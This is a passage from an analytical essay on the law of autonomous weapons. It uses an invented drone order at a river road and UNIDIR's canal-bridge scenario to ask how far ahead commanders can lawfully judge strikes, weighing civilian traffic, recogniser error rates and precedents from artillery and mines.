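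States and experts disagree about how much this requires. SIPRI reports that some read the duty to take constant care to spare civilians as requiring continuing supervision. Others reply that precautions are required only as far as they are practicable at the time, but do not say whether that means when the weapon is activated or when it reaches the target area. The difference matters at the river, where supervision may be feasible at activation but impossible forty minutes later, when the enemy starts jamming the link.

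The choice of weapon can settle part of the problem before the attack. The ICRC argues that an army with several suitable autonomous weapons may have to choose one that people can stop quickly, and that a weapon's speed doesn't excuse leaving people no chance to intervene. Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. The operator could warn the villagers to stay off the river road for two hours, but nobody could warn the driver of a particular car just before a strike unless a person or a machine had noticed the car.

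### The river order with numbers

An operator who sees an empty road in the box at activation may be able to rely on that picture for only a few minutes. Suppose, as an invented example, that civilian vehicles enter the box at random, at an average of six an hour. The chance that none enters within *t* hours is then *e* to the power of −6*t*, where *e* is about 2.718. That chance is 61 per cent over five minutes, 37 per cent over ten minutes, 5 per cent over half an hour and about six in a million over the full two hours.

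But a car inside the box isn't necessarily in danger. Suppose a strike endangers anyone on a 200-metre stretch of road, and cars drive along it at 30 kilometres an hour. Each car spends 24 seconds on the stretch, so the chance that at least one is there at a random moment is about 4 per cent. If the drones carry out four strikes at widely separated times, the chance that at least one endangers a car is about 15 per cent.

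The 4 per cent figure is the same for a strike in the fifth minute as for one in the hundredth, provided traffic stays at six vehicles an hour. This is a good argument for judging in advance. An observation that the road is empty soon goes out of date, but knowledge of how busy it usually is can stay accurate for much longer. Someone who has studied the road for a week may be better able to judge a strike two hours ahead than someone who only glanced at the camera picture at activation.

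A forecast based on usual traffic becomes unreliable once people start to flee. If the rate rises to sixty vehicles an hour, the chance of finding a car on the dangerous stretch at a given moment rises from 4 to 33 per cent. The drones' first strike might cause the villagers to leave, so the operator's own attack could make the forecast wrong.

Traffic also affects what share of the selected targets are civilian. Suppose four armoured vehicles and 12 civilian ones appear, and the recogniser, the software that compares camera images with the target profile, identifies 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for armour. On average, the drones would select 3.8 armoured vehicles (4 × 0.95) and 0.24 civilian ones (12 × 0.02), so about 6 per cent of the selected targets would be civilian. These figures exclude any errors in translating the order.

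| Invented case | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Average correct selections | Average wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road, two hours | 4 | 12 | 3.8 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Busy road, two hours | 4 | 120 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 39% |
| Busy road, only the ten minutes when the column is due | 4 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Quiet road, two hours, no enemy comes | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.24 | All |

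The recogniser is equally accurate in every row. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 2 per cent error rate even though, on the busy road, about two in five of the vehicles the weapon chose would be civilian. Engineers would have to cut the error rate to 0.2 per cent to bring that share down to 6 per cent.

Activating the drones for a shorter period achieves about the same result with the same software. If reconnaissance shows that the column will reach the river between 14:00 and 14:10, the operator can activate them for those ten minutes only. The recogniser then assesses all four armoured vehicles but never assesses most of the civilian ones. This only works if the reconnaissance is right about the timing. If the enemy never comes, any vehicle the drones select will be civilian. With 12 civilian vehicles and independent errors, the chance that the drones select at least one is about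 22 per cent.

Like translation errors, recognition errors can repeat. A tracked harvester that looks like a troop carrier may fool the software every time it passes.

The law doesn't set a permitted error rate. On the quiet road, an operator might be able to defend the order if stopping the armour mattered greatly and no safer method was feasible. On the busy road, where 39 per cent of the selected targets are civilian, an operator could hardly claim to have directed the attack at military objectives. Whether an order is lawful can therefore depend on the traffic where it is carried out. The ICRC would probably reject the order on both roads, since it considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

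### UNIDIR's canal bridge

Military lawyers can now practise on a published set of similar cases. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) describe fictional operations on land, at sea and in the air. They consulted military, technical and legal experts between September 2025 and January 2026. The compendium deliberately gives no legal conclusions, so readers can't use it to settle whether a particular attack would be lawful. It is more useful as evidence of which facts specialists think a commander needs.

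In a scenario close to the river order, a supply convoy is approaching a canal bridge at night on a road that civilians still use. The convoy has two military trucks, two armoured vehicles that may be escorts, and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles is carrying special munitions or air-defence parts, but the attackers can't tell which. Their surveillance keeps losing the convoy among the other traffic.

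A judgement made closer to the strike is not always a better one. Waiting for better information could make matters worse here, because cloud will weaken the sensors within the hour and the convoy may disperse into a more populated area beyond the bridge.

Persi Paoli and colleagues give each important fact a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. For example, civilian traffic is light during the attack in the favourable version, while in the adverse one civilian vehicles are mixed in with the convoy and crossing near the bridge. The mission is the same in both, which supports the point that an order's wording isn't enough to determine whether the order is lawful.

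One of the questions for lawyers is whether the weapon can verify that the proportionality assessment "remains valid immediately prior to the strike". A scenario about guarding a road, where traffic bunches unpredictably at narrow points, raises the same concern. The question makes sense only if an earlier assessment can stop being valid. It also leaves open whether software may do the checking. A drone could verify that no car is within 100 metres, but not that the gain from destroying a truck is still what the commander expected.

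Even when no civilians are nearby, the situation can change in ways that matter. In a third scenario, the attackers assault trenches in fog, hours from the nearest settlement. The lawyers still have to ask whether the weapon would recognise wounded soldiers, and one version adds a small military medical post among the troops. Similarly, an empty village would make the river order much easier to justify, but it wouldn't protect a crew that had surrendered.

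Scenarios can also help identify which limits would work, as Bruun (2024) does in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The SIPRI and ICRC report *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* proposes measures that include controls on the weapon, such as the types of target it may strike, and controls on the environment in which an army uses it. With the invented river numbers, controlling the environment is more effective. Halving the recogniser's error rate on the busy road would still leave 24 per cent of the selected targets wrong, whereas closing the road would remove the civilian vehicles.

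### What armies have done so far

Autonomous weapons are well established in war, but mostly under much easier conditions than those at the river. The ICRC reported in late 2025 that armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. Armies use most of these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay in one place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

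The ICRC describes the practice in general terms and doesn't document particular strikes, so its account doesn't show how often these weapons hit the wrong target.

The evidence about newer weapons is weaker. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence, a source from one side in the war, described what the Russian V2U drone can do, but this doesn't confirm that a V2U chose its own target in any given strike. Similarly, UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that a drone had picked a target by itself.

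It is much easier to confirm that a drone is capable of autonomous targeting than to confirm that it used that capability. Investigators can recover a drone and find a camera, a processor and target-recognition software. To learn whether a person approved its last strike, they would usually need the drone's data or the operator's records, which armies rarely publish in wartime. Reports of autonomous attacks from 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence on how far ahead people can judge a strike only if they show who or what selected the target.

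The ICRC sees armies moving towards conditions more like those at the river. It points to investment in swarms, in AI for targeting, and in autonomous weapons designed for attack rather than defence and for use against more types of target. As these weapons come into use outside the open sea and fenced areas, their long record in those places becomes less relevant.

### Reasonable foresight, artillery and mines

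Defenders of advance judgement can reply, as Singapore did at the GGE, that the law requires reasonable foresight, not certainty. They are right, and the ICRC's test has the same limit. If a landslide forty kilometres away unexpectedly diverts ambulances through the box, the operator isn't at fault for failing to predict it.

The standard still requires people to allow for what they know they can't predict. An operator may not know when the villagers will leave, but can easily foresee that they might. A reasonable operator would therefore shorten the period, close the road or have the drones hold fire near cars. Relying on the morning's traffic count instead would ignore an obvious danger.

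Artillery shells also land after the decision to fire them. If a shell spends thirty seconds in the air, and vehicles enter the area at six an hour, the chance that none arrives during the flight is about 95 per cent. Nobody can call the shell back, but the gunner's information has had little time to become outdated. Commanders also schedule bombardments hours ahead, which is more like the river order. Yet somebody can normally cancel a scheduled bombardment until the guns fire, so the judgement can still be corrected for most of that time.

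The more useful measure is therefore the time between a person's last real chance to stop the strike and the strike. With a working link and an attentive operator, this may be only a few seconds for a drone, as it is for a shell. If jamming begins five minutes after activation, it could be almost two hours, so a drone group out of contact has more in common with a minefield than with artillery.

Mines are the best precedent for letting people judge a strike well in advance. Someone who lays an anti-vehicle mine doesn't know which vehicle will set it off, or when, and the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines did not ban anti-vehicle mines. Existing law therefore doesn't always require a person to judge each explosion as it happens. But the ICRC notes that armies have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and with unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

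Persi Paoli and colleagues ask, in a scenario set in a forest, whether an autonomous weapon could deny ground to an enemy much as "a properly demarcated minefield" does. The markings are important because they let civilians see the danger and stay away. The box at the river exists only on the operator's screen. The army could put up signs and close the road for two hours, but this would reveal the trap to the enemy. If the order is meant to stop vehicles from crossing, revealing the trap might matter very little, since an enemy who knows about the drones may decide not to cross.
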